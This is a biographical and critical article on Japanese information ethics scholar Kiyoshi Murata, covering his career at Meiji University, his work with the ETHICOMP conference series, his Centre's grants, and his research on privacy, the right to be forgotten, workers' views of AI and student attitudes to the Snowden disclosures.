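# Kiyoshi Murata (村田潔): career and work in business information ethics

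## Education, academic posts and roles in the computer ethics community

Kiyoshi Murata (村田潔) is a Japanese scholar of information ethics and professor of management information systems at Meiji University's School of Commerce in Tokyo. Murata directs the university's Centre for Business Information Ethics, which opened in April 2006. Murata is known mainly for research on what companies owe to society when they build and use information and communication technology (ICT), and for helping to run ETHICOMP, an international conference series on the ethical and social impacts of ICT, over many years. Meiji University's staff entry, *MURATA Kiyoshi*, lists the speciality as "organisational information ethics" (組織情報倫理), Murata's term for information ethics that takes into account how organisations decide and act.

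### What information ethics studies

Information ethics, also called computer ethics, is the study of the moral and social effects of developing and using ICT. In *The development and use of ICT for human flourishing and prosperity of society*, an essay for general readers, Murata (2013) wrote that the field's practical purpose is to analyse the social risks of ICT and recommend policies for dealing with them. Murata dated serious research to the mid-1980s and put the number of active researchers at a little over 200 worldwide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer and Information Ethics* traces the field further back, to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, and uses "computer ethics" for only one part of it. The distinction matters little in Murata's circles, because ETHICOMP defines computer ethics broadly enough to include philosophical, professional and practical questions.

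Computer security engineers try to keep data and systems out of the wrong hands, while people working in information ethics ask what that protection is for and who is worse off because of it. Murata gives the example of tools that guard personal information and trade secrets but also let criminal organisations hide their dealings. Better security tools cannot settle this conflict, because crime control and the protection of information are both worth having and someone has to weigh one against the other.

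Law does not settle such matters either. Murata (2016) explained in *企業における情報倫理* ("Information Ethics in Companies") that ICT spreads across borders and faster than any earlier wave of mechanisation. Problems therefore arise for which laws and rules are missing or do not fit, and sometimes there is not even a procedure for making new ones. The 2013 essay adds that some harms of a new system are hard to recognise at the start and become plain only ten or twenty years later, when nobody can repair them. Some conduct also breaks no rule but still calls for judgement. Murata observed that social media companies set their services to share openly by default and put the controls where few users find them. Users have formally chosen to share, but whether that choice should count is an ethical question, and a company could obey the law and keep its servers perfectly secure without considering it.

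### From Tsukuba to Meiji

Murata came to business information ethics from economics and management. The dates here come from Murata's profile (*村田 潔*) on researchmap, Japan's national database of researchers, as it stood in March 2026. Murata entered the University of Tsukuba in April 1976, graduated in March 1980 and stayed for graduate study in economics, leaving the doctoral programme in March 1987. The only degree listed is a bachelor's in social science from Tsukuba. This did not prevent an academic career, because many scholars in the Japanese social sciences at the time completed the required doctoral study and went straight to a teaching post without submitting a thesis.

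Murata's first post was at Hokkaido Women's Junior College, from April 1987 to March 1990, followed by five years at Surugadai University. Murata moved to Meiji in April 1995, has been a full professor there since April 1997, and has also directed the Centre since April 2006. Both posts were current on researchmap in March 2026, and Meiji's staff entry still listed Murata as professor in September 2026.

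Murata dates the turn to information ethics to 1997, the year of the professorship. Before then, according to the biography on researchmap, Murata worked on economics, operational research (the use of mathematical methods to plan and run an organisation's activities), business administration and management information systems (the study of how firms use computers to run their operations). The biography gives no reason for the change, but the last of these subjects is close to information ethics. A scholar who studies how a company designs and uses its information systems already examines the company, its engineers and its data, and needs only to ask how the systems affect people outside the firm.

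Murata gives this date himself, and it marks when the study began, which may be some time before it produced results. The change was public by March 2007, when Murata and Teruya Nagao gave a paper at ETHICOMP on the foundations of professional ethics in Japan. He did not leave his earlier subject entirely. He is still professor of management information systems, and the graduate courses on Meiji's staff entry are all in that subject. The section on Murata's staff in the Centre for Business Information Ethics' *About the centre* lists e-business, information quality and knowledge management alongside privacy, surveillance and the professional standards of ICT engineers. In March 2026 researchmap listed 128 papers, 27 books and 160 talks under these headings.

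### De Montfort University and the research leave of 2023–24

Murata's main tie outside Japan is to the Centre for Computing and Social Responsibility (CCSR) at De Montfort University in Leicester, a research centre for information ethics founded by Simon Rogerson. Murata was a visiting researcher there from April 2003 to March 2005 and has been affiliated with the centre as an international research associate since 2005. The affiliation helped in 2023, when Murata returned to Leicester on research leave and, by Murata's own account, could go straight into detailed discussions with people Murata knew from earlier work.

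That account, which Meiji University published, describes about five months abroad under the theme "Cyborg ethics: a cross-cultural comparative study of the mechanisation of human beings". During the leave, Murata studied cyborg devices, which are digital devices that people wear or have implanted for non-medical purposes, and the habit among individuals and organisations of handing intellectual work over to AI systems. In both cases he wanted to establish the ethical and social problems, the responsibilities of the organisations and individuals involved, and what they should do before the problems arise.

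Murata was an honorary professor at De Montfort's Faculty of Computing, Engineering and Media until 4 January 2024. Murata talked with Neil McBride and Catherine Flick, who moved to Staffordshire University during the stay, about how companies should organise responsibility for advanced ICT. Murata planned to use the results of these discussions in papers based on a survey of attitudes to corporate ethics, run in Japan in July and August 2023. On 6 December, at a CCSR workshop on AI and ChatGPT in public policy, Murata exchanged views on regulation with British researchers and European Union policymakers.

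Murata and Rogerson met on 15 December and discussed how to bring information ethics to people who will never read a journal article. Rogerson's comments led Murata to think that poems, plays and acrostics might help. The leave report includes four English acrostics, spelling DYSTOPIA, KAFKA, CYBORG and TRUTH, that condense three of Murata's publications. Murata found the approach interesting but difficult, because scholars would have to learn a new craft and universities would have to decide whether to give any credit for it.

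From 5 January 2024 Murata was a visiting researcher at the Faculty of Economics and Business of the Complutense University of Madrid, hosted by Mario Arias-Oliva, a collaborator of more than twenty years. The two worked on what "responsibility" and "ethical practice" mean in organisational information ethics, and agreed to run the 2023 survey among engineers, company employees and students in Spain to compare the country with Japan. Murata and Ramón Alberto Carrasco, a Complutense statistician, agreed to begin joint research on the ethics of generative AI in June 2024. Murata also lectured to master's students on how to study business and information ethics, and gave an invited talk at the University of León on Japanese attitudes to business ethics. Murata brought seven Meiji students to Madrid for a two-day seminar, where they drew up business proposals in English with nine Complutense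 students.

By March 2024 the leave had therefore produced mostly agreements, plans and contacts, and any findings came later. One project can be traced to a later paper, on ethics education for business people, which Murata presented in Lisbon in September 2025. The paper drew on a Japanese survey of engineers, employees and students, also run in July and August 2023, which appears to be the one discussed in Leicester.

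Murata also received an award during his leave. On 26 January 2024, at the Círculo de Bellas Artes in Madrid, he was honoured as one of the "15 Mejores Médicos y Científicos 2023" (15 Best Doctors and Scientists 2023), a list under the name of the magazine *Urban Beat*. A Spanish non-profit cultural organisation made the selection, and according to Murata it chose him for two decades of joint research with scholars at Spanish universities. The award is better understood as public recognition in Spain than as a judgement by specialists in the field. Murata called it unexpected. His researchmap profile lists five awards in all.

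### ETHICOMP

ETHICOMP also began at CCSR. Rogerson and the American philosopher Terrell Ward Bynum founded the conference series in 1995, and its main meetings take place roughly every eighteen months. According to the University of La Rioja's *ETHICOMP 2024*, authors submit an extended abstract of 1,000 to 1,500 words, and those whose abstracts pass review may write a full paper. The meetings are small, with 100 registrations and 82 papers in 2021. In a field of that size, the few people who regularly help organise the meetings have considerable influence over who meets whom, and Murata has been one of them since at least 2007.

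Meiji University hosted ETHICOMP from 27 to 29 March 2007, according to the Research Center on Computing and Society's *ethicomp2007 tokyo japan*, which names Bynum, Rogerson and Murata as conference directors. The formal host was Meiji's Global e-SCM Research Center, not the Centre that Murata had opened the year before. ETHICOMP's own list has 22 conferences from 1995 to 2025, and Tokyo's is the only one held outside Europe. Thompson noted in *Globalisation and the IT Professional* that the theme in the call for papers was how to bridge the global nature of ICT and the local nature of human beings. Murata used nearly the same words in the 2013 essay, arguing that ICT policy has to be acceptable globally and realistic locally.

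Murata's keynote at the 2010 conference in Tarragona, Spain, followed the same line of thought. Its title was "Information Ethics and Culture: Revisiting Traditional Japanese Ethical Values", according to the programme kept by the Research Center on Computing and Society. Arias-Oliva, later the host in Madrid, co-directed the Tarragona conference.

Murata has served twice on the steering committee, from 2012 to 2015 and again since 2021. His second term began with an election in which six candidates stood for six seats and about 60 of some 200 eligible people voted, according to the minutes of ETHICOMP (2021). The same minutes show that members choose the next host and the dates, comment on the call for papers, suggest speakers, and act as reviewers when abstracts arrive late. They chose early March for the 2024 meeting partly because the Japanese academic year starts in April. Murata attended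 nine of the eleven meetings for which the committee published minutes between September 2021 and May 2023.

Murata's largest role was at the 2024 conference in Logroño, Spain, but the records differ on his title. The leave report lists him as programme chair, responsible for putting the whole programme together. The steering committee's website gives that title to Ana María Lara Palma of the University of Burgos. The front pages of the proceedings, which accompany the published copy of *(Ref)using AI* by Gabriels, van Lookeren Campagne and Verstrynge (2024), list five joint presidents of the scientific committee, including Murata and Lara Palma. Several people probably shared the job. Murata also chaired the opening panel, "Are we living in a 'smart ethical' society?", as the programme in the University of La Rioja's *ETHICOMP 2024* shows.

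Murata has edited conference proceedings as well as organising conferences. He is one of five editors of the 2024 proceedings, *Smart Ethics in the Digital World*, and co-edited a companion volume of full papers that appeared two months later. His researchmap profile lists six books from the University of La Rioja's press, two for each year in which the university hosted the conference (2020, 2021 and 2024). Editors of such volumes collect the papers, oversee review and revision, and put dozens of manuscripts into one format. The organisers of the 2022 meeting told the steering committee that the formatting had required a lot of extra work.

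At the 2025 conference in Lisbon, Murata sat on the keynote panel that opened the first day, a debate on the benefits and dangers of AI. According to the programme (ETHICOMP, 2025), Rogerson chaired the panel, and Murata, Shalini Kesar, Xenia Ziouvelou and António Duarte Santos each had up to five minutes for an opening statement. The rest of the ninety minutes was mostly for debate and questions. The timetable in the Universidade Autónoma de Lisboa's *CONFERÊNCIA* also lists Murata as presenting the paper on ethics education that day and chairing another session in the afternoon.

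### Learned societies and journals

Murata's most senior office in Japan was the presidency of the Japan Society for Information and Management (日本情報経営学会), which he held for the academic years 2016 to 2019 (April 2016 to March 2020, if both years are counted in full). *Murata Kiyoshi*, a profile on the website of INSEIT, an international society for ethics and information technology, still lists the presidency as a current post and evidently dates from those years. The Japanese society studies how organisations manage information, so Murata, a specialist in ethics, led a body whose members mostly study something else. It publishes the *Journal of Information and Management*, supports members' research projects and holds national conferences. Murata has stayed active there since his presidency, with several talks at each of the two 2025 conferences, the 88th in July and the 89th in December.

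Murata's other positions are less demanding. Since 2012 Murata has been an adviser to the Computer Ethics Society, based in Hong Kong. Rogerson's curriculum vitae on PhilPeople lists the same kind of role, also from 2012, as "Honorary Adviser", which suggests that the society wanted advice and a known name and did not expect its advisers to manage anything. In June 2019 Murata gave a keynote address in Seville to the European Academy of Management and Business Economics (AEDEM), a society of management scholars based in Spain. Murata also gives invited talks to working engineers, including talks in 2025 to the Japanese Society of Tribologists, whose members study friction and wear, and to the electrical and electronics section of the Institution of Professional Engineers, Japan.

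Murata sat on the editorial boards of five journals in March 2026, according to researchmap. Three cover the ethics and social effects of computing: *Digital Society*, the *ACM Journal on Responsible Computing* and the *Journal of Information, Communication and Ethics in Society*. The other two, the *Journal of Management and Business Education* and the *European Journal of Management and Business Economics*, cover business and management.

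Board members usually review submissions, suggest other reviewers and advise on a journal's direction, while the editor decides what to print. Murata's longest documented connection is with the *Journal of Information, Communication and Ethics in Society*, of which Rogerson is editor emeritus. The older biography on the Centre's website already mentions it, along with two Japanese journals of information management that are no longer on the list.

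## The Centre for Business Information Ethics at Meiji University

Murata founded the Centre in 2006 to study information ethics in business organisations. A research centre in this field could just as well start from the engineers who write software or the public that uses it. He explained his choice of business in two later papers, *Information Ethics in Business Organisations* (2010) and the longer 2016 paper on companies.

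### The case for organisational information ethics

Business information ethics looks first at companies because they make most of the technology. Murata wrote in 2016 that profit-making firms develop and operate most ICT in the advanced economies, and that a government or city that needs an information system almost always hires a private firm to build and run it. Laws and public opinion can change how ICT affects people, but mostly by changing what companies do.

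Murata also described information systems as amplifiers of power gaps, because a firm that uses them gains further influence over individuals and other organisations. To explain how this affects a firm's decisions, Murata borrowed an idea from the philosopher Tomonobu Imamichi. In the traditional account of action, which goes back to Aristotle, a person wants something and looks for the best means of getting it. An organisation with a powerful, general-purpose technology starts with the means and chooses one of the many ends it could serve. A retailer with years of purchase records, for instance, may look for new uses for them. The moral question is then which end to choose, and the group that chooses tends to favour itself. Murata calls this group selfishness "nosism", from the Latin for "we". Because the choice affects so many people, Murata holds that a company's responsibility must be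 as wide as its power.

So advice for individuals will often fail to address the problem. Japanese schools and many universities teach information ethics largely as good manners and obedience to the law online, which Murata thinks reduces it to a list of don'ts. Professional ethics for engineers comes closer to the problem, but most ICT engineers are company employees. They work in teams under competitive pressure, and their influence comes more from belonging to a firm than to a profession. An engineer who wants outside opinions on a new system can do little if the employer regards the design as a trade secret.

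Companies tend to discuss ethics as a cost. Murata recalled that many business people objected to Japan's data protection and internal control laws because they feared a "compliance recession". Murata thinks two common replies to this objection fail. The argument that good conduct pays in the long run implies that a firm should behave badly whenever that pays better. The argument that society now demands good conduct implies that bad conduct was acceptable before anyone complained. Murata instead argues that irresponsible companies destroy the social basis on which they exist.

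This is the weakest step in the argument. A warning of self-destruction still appeals to the company's interest, so a firm that expected to escape the consequences could ignore it. Murata gives a better reason in the same paper, saying that companies propose values to society through their products and are therefore moral agents from the start. If so, a firm has to answer for its systems whether or not anyone can punish it.

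Murata wants companies to check what they build against values that people already recognise, such as privacy, equal opportunity and free speech, and to look for conflicts between them. The company should then tell the people concerned, listen to how they see the problem and agree on a response. Murata expects such agreements to be temporary, because the technology keeps changing. Disclosure is the weak point of this proposal, since firms keep early designs secret, as Murata acknowledges. Murata calls for new forums for these discussions but doesn't say who could make a company take part. In the 2010 paper, Murata looked for the remedy in a new understanding of companies, markets and capitalism from society's point of view, which is a lot to expect of managers who also have to release products.

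### Staff and funding

The Centre for Business Information Ethics is mainly a network of people based elsewhere. Its undated staff list has 24 names. Murata's deputy director is Andrew A. Adams, who trained in computer science and law. The two research fellows, Thomas Taro Lennerfors and Ryoko Asai, also have posts at Uppsala University in Sweden. The other twenty are research associates, thirteen of them from outside Meiji, including Yohko Orito of Ehime University. Half of the associates teach in faculties of business, commerce or economics. Only one person on the list, Eiichi Moriya, gives the Centre itself as an affiliation. INSEIT's *Adams A. Andrew* describes the deputy director as an unpaid research associate.

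The Centre needs grants to do research. KAKEN, Japan's public database of research grants, lists 2.86 million yen for *Studies on business information ethics*, a project that Murata led from 2010 to 2012. The project covered privacy, professional standards among ICT engineers, gender in computerised workplaces and digital identity, and included policy recommendations for companies. From April 2011 to June 2012, the KDDI Foundation, named after a Japanese telecoms company, funded a joint study by the Centre and the University of Reading comparing young people's online behaviour in Japan and the UK.

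In April 2012 the Centre for Business Information Ethics announced two awards. The one more important to its purpose came from the education ministry's Programme for Strategic Research Bases at Private Universities, which funded Murata's project "Organisational Information Ethics" from 2012 to 2016. The award also helped pay for the research behind the 2016 paper. The other funded a project on personal information and social media, led by Adams. KAKEN's *Organisational and Individual Behaviour, and Personal Information Protection* lists Murata and Orito among the co-investigators.

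A larger research grant followed, with 13 million yen in direct costs for 2013 to 2015, nearly six times the direct costs of the 2010 project. Murata (2016) reported in *Cross-cultural analysis on alienation caused by ICT-based services and organisational social responsibility* that the grant funded research on how personalised services, which companies offer with good intentions, come to treat a person as a divisible set of data.

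The Centre also hosted a conference of privacy researchers from across the Asia-Pacific region in July 2014, according to Meiji University's *Holding of the 4th International Conference of the Asia Privacy Scholars Network* (2014). In September 2019 it hosted an international conference of the management academy AEDEM, and Murata's leave report mentions a March 2024 agreement to keep the two organisations working together.

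Murata later had three European Union grants, according to researchmap. They ran from May 2018 to April 2021, from January 2021 to October 2022 and from January 2024 to June 2026. The second grant's dates match those of EU-Japan.AI, a project on AI in manufacturing. The third grant falls under Horizon Europe, the EU's current research programme, and may have grown out of the second. *Catching up with EU-Japan.AI*, an article on CORDIS, the European Commission's website for research results, mentions later joint work by European and Japanese researchers on the ethical and social problems of AI, but it doesn't name the project, so the connection is uncertain.

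### The claim to be Japan's only institute

The Centre for Business Information Ethics describes itself as the only research institute in Japan that studies information ethics in business organisations. The biography on researchmap omits the limit to business and describes the Centre as the only institute in the country that studies information ethics at all.

The wider version of the claim no longer holds. Osaka University has a centre for the ethical, legal and social issues of new technology, and the university's report series, *ELSI NOTE*, covers generative AI in schools, AI that assesses suspected child abuse, blockchain and teenagers' use of social media. The centre is also a partner in an EU-funded project on AI ethics, described in Osaka University's *Operationalizing AI Ethics for Learning and Practice*. Kyoto University also worked on the subject in earlier years. Its *Information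 Ethics* describes work on the foundations of the field at the Faculty of Letters, though this was a project rather than an institute.

The narrower claim, that Murata's Centre is the only institute in Japan devoted to information ethics in business, is more plausible. Osaka's researchers have written reports on the online marketplace Mercari and on how Nintendo launched the Switch 2, but business is only one of their subjects.

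### EU-Japan.AI and the survey of manufacturing workers

The Centre was the research partner in Tokyo for EU-Japan.AI, which ran from January 2021 to October 2022 and was funded by Horizon 2020, the EU's previous research programme. CORDIS's *EU and Japan join forces for smart manufacturing* classes the project as a coordination and support action, a type of grant that funds networking and information sharing more than new research. The Austrian company MINDS & SPARKS coordinated the partners, who built a website to connect manufacturers, researchers and funders. They also held workshops and roundtables, according to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*.

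The project's main original research was a survey of manufacturing workers about AI in their workplace. The partners noted in *EU-Japan.AI Survey of Manufacturing Workers’ Attitudes to AI* that earlier studies had mostly asked managers what they expected from AI in factories, and that few had asked the people whose jobs were at stake. Adams and Unanue Calvo (2024) reported the results in a four-page extended abstract for ETHICOMP, *A Preliminary Survey of Manufacturing Workers About AI in Their Workplace*. Iraide Unanue Calvo works at Tecnalia, a Spanish research company that was also a partner in the project. Adams and Unanue Calvo thank Murata among those who helped to translate, run and analyse the survey.

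In the summer of 2022, recruitment firms found 1,082 non-managerial manufacturing workers in eight countries, including 222 in Japan. The workers responded to 19 statements on a seven-point scale, by telephone in Slovenia and online everywhere else. Adams and Unanue Calvo report the results in words rather than percentages. In the table, "high" and "moderate" are degrees of agreement, and "disagree" means moderate disagreement.

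| Statement | Greece | Germany, Austria, Switzerland | Spain | UK | Slovenia | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is already important in my workplace | High | High | Moderate | Moderate | Disagree | Disagree |
| AI could make me more productive | High | High | High | Moderate | Neutral | Neutral |
| AI could replace most or all of my job | High | High | Neutral | Neutral | Disagree | Disagree |
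| I could easily find an equivalent job | High | High | Moderate | Neutral | Neutral | Disagree |
| My employer has trained me well enough for new technology | High | High | Moderate | Moderate | Neutral | Disagree |
| Humans should have final control | High | High | High | High | High | High |

The last row is the clearest result, since workers in every country wanted people to keep final control over AI in manufacturing. The differences between countries are harder to interpret. Greek workers agreed strongly that AI could replace most of their job and also that it would help them keep it. They agreed strongly that their employer would retrain workers displaced by AI, and just as strongly that it would make some or all of them redundant. Some respondents may have tended to agree with any statement they read. The survey also didn't define AI, so workers in different countries may have had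 different machines in mind.

Japanese workers seem to have been more unfamiliar with AI than afraid of it. They had little experience of it at work and did not expect it to take their jobs, but they also doubted that they could easily find equivalent work if they lost them. OECD's *AI use in the Japanese workplace* reports a smaller share of AI users in Japan than in other countries. OECD's *Preparing for the impact of AI on job quantity and skills needs* adds that among Japanese workers who use AI, more expect it to create jobs than to destroy them, while the reverse is true of workers in firms without it. The neutral answers of 2022 may therefore reflect unfamiliarity, and they do not reliably predict what the same workers would say after a year of using AI.

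### The 2013 policy statement

Murata has also commented on public policy as director. In an essay that Meiji University published in August 2013, he gave four warnings about Japan.

The first concerns free online services. Murata argued that users' personal information acts as a currency for these services, because the company analyses what people post about themselves and others and sells advertisers the chance to reach those likely to be interested. Few people who follow the industry would now dispute this.

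The second is about My Number, the system that gives every resident of Japan a unique identity number. Parliament had passed the legislation in May 2013, promising fairer taxes, more efficient social security and better disaster relief. Murata accepted these benefits but asked what would happen once many kinds of personal information were linked to one number. Murata also blamed the law's easy passage on young people's indifference to politics and an uncritical press, without offering evidence for either.

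Japan began using the numbers in January 2016. In 2023 the government found thousands of cases in which officials or insurers had linked a person's number to someone else's records, including health insurance data. Linking had caused harm within the ten or twenty years that Murata allowed for such risks to show. But the cause was largely clerical error, which can be corrected, whereas Murata had warned of irreparable damage. The essay says only that "something inconvenient" might happen, which is too vague to be much of a prediction.

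The third warning, about weak privacy protection, is now the most outdated. Murata quoted a visiting Australian researcher who called the Japanese system "bonsai privacy protection", meaning that it was mostly for show. His main example was the lack of a privacy commissioner. Japan has had an independent regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, since January 2016. In January 2019 the European Commission recognised Japan's protection as adequate, which lets companies send personal data there from the EU without extra safeguards. Murata noted in 2016 that Japan's 2003 law had failed to win that approval.

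Murata also complained that Japanese policymakers ignored newer European rights, and less has changed on these. The Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that people can have search results about them removed, but only where their privacy clearly outweighs the public's interest in the information. A 2020 revision of the law let people request their data in electronic form but gave them no general right to have it moved to another company.

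The fourth warning came from a lecture at which Murata told engineers to consider the social effects of their systems. One engineer replied that their job was to serve customers and that the market would decide whether a system was good. Murata answered in the essay that engineers can judge the risks more accurately than anyone else and should put the public interest first. By 2016 Murata was less confident in their foresight, writing that even engineers find it hard to predict what harm a system will do and to whom.

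A single remark at a lecture is weak evidence about a whole profession, and Japanese engineers do have a written standard. The code of the Information Processing Society of Japan (IPSJ) commits members to avoid harming others and to respect their privacy. But it applies only to members, and an engineer who invokes it against an employer still has to work there.

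## Research with Yohko Orito, Andrew A. Adams and European colleagues

Murata has done most of his research on privacy, state surveillance and devices in the body with colleagues from the Centre or with management scholars in Spain.

### The main collaborators

Yohko Orito, of the Faculty of Collaborative Regional Innovation at Ehime University, co-wrote nearly all of the privacy papers. Orito's own research is on dataveillance, the monitoring of people through the records they leave in databases. Meiji University's *English papers* includes a 2009 paper by Orito on the "silent control" that dataveillance systems make possible.

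Andrew A. Adams, deputy director of the Centre for Business Information Ethics, was still at the University of Reading when he first wrote with Murata and Orito about privacy in Japan. According to the Centre, he has a doctorate in computer science from St Andrews and a master's degree in law from Reading, and was a founding member of the Open Rights Group, which campaigns for digital rights in Britain.

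Thomas Taro Lennerfors is a professor of engineering science at Uppsala University, with a doctorate in industrial management from Stockholm's Royal Institute of Technology. Lennerfors brought an interest in philosophy to the group, and edited *Ethics and Sustainability in Digital Cultures* (2023) with Murata. Ryoko Asai has a doctorate in politics from Meiji and has worked at Ruhr University Bochum in Germany. Asai studies gender and computing, and wrote a 2010 paper with Murata on who holds back women's careers in the Japanese ICT industry.

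Mario Arias-Oliva, who hosted Murata in Madrid in 2024, was at Rovira i Virgili University in Tarragona when he and Murata published their first comparison of Japan and Spain on cyborg devices. Jorge Pelegrín-Borondo teaches at the University of La Rioja's Faculty of Economics and Business. Arias-Oliva and Pelegrín-Borondo approach implants much as market researchers would, by asking what makes people want them.

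### Privacy after the 2005 data protection law

Japan's first data protection law for private companies came fully into force on 1 April 2005. Later that month a train crashed on the Fukuchiyama line in western Japan, and hospitals cited the law when they refused to tell relatives who the victims were and what condition they were in. In *Rethinking the Concept of Information Privacy* (2007), Orito and Murata described other reactions to the law. Parents and students kept their details off school lists, and some people refused to fill in the census, even though the law did not cover it. Companies avoided legal uses of data because none wanted to be the first taken to court.

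Orito and Murata traced part of the problem to the idea of privacy behind the law. The law follows the OECD's 1980 guidelines, which rest on the American scholar Alan Westin's 1967 definition of privacy as a right to decide when, how and to what extent others learn about oneself. When Westin wrote, large organisations mostly kept their files to themselves. Now they can copy records without loss, pass them on and match them with other records, and no individual can keep track. Orito and Murata concluded that people cannot in practice exercise a right to control the circulation of their data. They also feared that organisations would be unable to function if very many people asked to check their records.

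They proposed transferring part of the right, and part of the ownership of the data, to the organisations that hold the data. In return, these organisations would become fiduciaries, obliged to look after the interests of the people concerned, much as trustees do. Individuals would still have a right to accurate records, to protection from improper disclosure and to have their data used for their own welfare. They could also have that use stopped if they had rational grounds and followed an agreed procedure. The journal version, *Rethinking the concept of the right to information privacy* (Murata and Orito, 2008), emphasises restricting what organisations do with personal information, so that people remain free even when little about them is hidden.

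The 2007 text's diagnosis has held up better than its proposed remedy. Hardly anyone today could list the companies that hold their data. But the remedy relies mostly on "socially authorised" rules and standards, and the text does not say who would authorise them. A person who wants to know whether a company is using data for their welfare also needs to see the data, and Orito and Murata treated such requests as a threat to the company's work. Yet European law had given people rights of access and correction since the 1990s, and businesses there continued to operate. The proposal also requires more trust in companies than Murata's later warning about group selfishness would justify.

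### The right to forget and to be forgotten

In *The Right to Forget/Be Forgotten* (2011), Murata and Orito applied the same premise to memory. They argued that forgetting helps people get over shame and trauma, forgive one another and change. Databases and the web now hold much of what people used to remember or forget for themselves, and the people concerned have little control over it. A personalised advertisement or an old post can bring back something a person had managed to leave behind. Murata and Orito thought that markets and technology both made forgetting harder and that existing social norms did not prevent this, so a new norm or legal right might be necessary.

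Murata and Orito proposed two rights. The right to forget protects people from being made to recall, against their will, something they would otherwise never have recalled. The right to be forgotten protects people from any use of information about them that harms them. European campaigners were then asking for a right to have data erased, which Murata and Orito considered a mistake because it assumed that people could regain control over where their information went.

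Murata and Orito called both definitions provisional, and both are very broad. For example, a true report of a politician's corruption and a bank's refusal to lend to someone who has defaulted both use information about a person and harm that person. Murata and Orito accepted that the right would sometimes have to give way to free speech and the public's right to know, but they gave no test for deciding when. The right to forget has another difficulty, because a company cannot know which photograph a customer would rather not see again.

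European law has since moved partly towards both positions. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that people can ask a search engine to remove certain results from searches for their name. The original page stays online, so the ruling restricts one harmful use of the information but largely leaves its circulation alone, which is close to what Murata and Orito wanted. However, the ruling depends on people being able to make demands of an identifiable company, and Murata and Orito had doubted that individuals could still exercise that kind of control.

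### Whether Japan has its own sense of privacy

The law of 2005 also raised the question of whether Japan had merely imported the idea of privacy. The American anthropologist Ruth Benedict wrote in 1946 that Japanese communities had little privacy, and pointed to the thin walls of the houses. In *The Japanese Sense of Information Privacy*, Adams, Murata and Orito (2009) called this an academic myth that confuses physical privacy with information privacy. They argued that people developed rules about information precisely because the walls were thin. Under what they call the "as-if" tradition, someone who overhears a couple quarrelling behaves as if they had heard nothing, unless the couple ask for help. Like the 2008 proposal, the custom limits what people do with information they already have.

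How much a person reveals depends on how close the listener is. Japanese speakers distinguish *uchi*, the inside group, from *soto*, the outsiders they deal with regularly, and who belongs to each group depends on who is present. Adams and colleagues illustrate this with an invented sales meeting. Two engineers from the same department talk frankly about its problems but become guarded when a colleague from finance comes in. When a sales representative from another firm arrives, all three become one inside group and would refer even to their own company president in humble terms.

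*Tanin*, or strangers, are outside both groups. People could tell strangers quite a lot because they would probably never meet again. Networked databases changed this, since banks, tax offices and online shops keep what they learn and deal with the same person for years. On this account, Japan passed data protection laws because the old customs could no longer protect privacy that people already valued.

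Adams, Murata and Orito also cite the constitution of 1889, which protected the secrecy of letters, and a 1964 case in which a Tokyo court recognised a right to privacy after a politician sued over a Yukio Mishima novel based on his marriage. In 2002, 76% of respondents to a newspaper poll wanted the government to postpone Jukinet, a national network of residents' records. This is good evidence that the Japanese cared about information privacy before 2005, but weaker evidence that the concern was traditional, because the drafters of the 1889 constitution drew heavily on European models and the court in 1964 was interpreting a constitution adopted under American occupation.

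Orito and Murata had earlier taken nearly the opposite view. In an abstract kept by the Research Center on Computing and Society, they described privacy as an imported idea for ordinary Japanese people, who took it to mean that anyone could refuse interference at will. The 2007 text repeated that the Japanese attach less importance to the right than Westerners do. The two views are compatible, because people can observe strict customs about information and still care little about a legal right with a foreign name. But culture then explains both the weak demand for a law before 2000, when people supposedly expected companies to honour the as-if tradition, and Japan's rapid adoption of one afterwards, so neither outcome could have counted against the cultural explanation.

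The same papers also give more ordinary causes. Orito and Murata mention pressure from abroad, including the EU's 1995 data protection directive. The 2009 paper adds that Japanese characters made it hard to exchange personal data between computer systems until the 1990s, and that the dispute over Jukinet led directly to the new law. These causes would have had much the same effect whatever the Japanese thought about insiders and outsiders.

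The objection has practical consequences. In *Socio‐cultural analysis of personal information leakage in Japan*, Orito and Murata (2008) argued that Japan could not get an effective law by copying Western ones and needed one that reflected its own culture. The value of that advice depends on how accurately they described the culture. In *Privacy. An Intercultural Perspective*, Capurro (2005) had already proposed studying how Japanese and Western ideas are intertwined, rather than only contrasting two apparently fixed conceptions. Murata had relied on cultural explanations for more than fifteen years when he and Lennerfors discussed their use in a paper that appeared online in April 2021 (dated by Meiji University's *Kiyoshi Murata*).

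### Young people and the Snowden disclosures

Surveys of several countries can partly test such explanations, and the largest that Murata helped to run was about state surveillance. In June 2013 newspapers began to publish documents from Edward Snowden, a contractor at the US National Security Agency (NSA), which described mass surveillance by the NSA and its British partner, GCHQ. *Following Snowden* (Murata, Adams and Lara Palma, 2017) introduced a study of what students thought of this, which was piloted in two countries, then revised and run in eight. *State Surveillance in Japan* (Murata, Orito and Fukuta, 2018) dates the fieldwork to October and November 2014.

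The questionnaire asked how important privacy was, how well students understood it and which organisations and technologies threatened it. It then asked whether they had heard of Snowden's revelations, whether he had served or harmed the public good, and whether they would do the same. Students answered the last question twice, once imagining themselves as Americans and once imagining they had made a similar discovery about their own government. The table gives the main results from *Following Snowden Around the World* (Adams, Murata and colleagues, 2017). The score runs from −2 (harmed the public good a lot) to +2 (served it a lot), and the second column shows how many students answered the question about whether they had heard of the revelations.

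| Country | Students | Had heard | Score | Would do the same as an American | Would do the same at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 246 | 76.4% | 0.64 | 39.2% | 25.8% |
| Germany | 76 | 97.4% | 1.10 | 40.4% | 60.4% |
| Japan | 1,513 | 43.8% | 0.17 | 14.1% | 15.4% |
| Mexico | 150 | 46.7% | 0.58 | 63.8% | 64.8% |
| New Zealand | 41 | 70.7% | 0.95 | 54.2% | 62.5% |
| Spain | 204 | 59.3% | 0.76 | 59.6% | 62.8% |
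| Sweden | 190 | 94.2% | 1.31 | 47.3% | 67.2% |
| Taiwan | 101 | 46.5% | 0.50 | 50.9% | 56.4% |

Japan differs from the other countries in almost every column. Of the 662 Japanese students who had heard of the revelations, only 155 (23%) had changed how they communicated, while in the other countries about half or more had done so. Many Japanese students said they did not want to risk a comfortable life, even for something they thought right. Chinese students feared punishment for themselves and their families, which helps explain why fewer would act at home than in America. Swedish students trusted their own government to treat a whistleblower fairly but had less faith in the American one.

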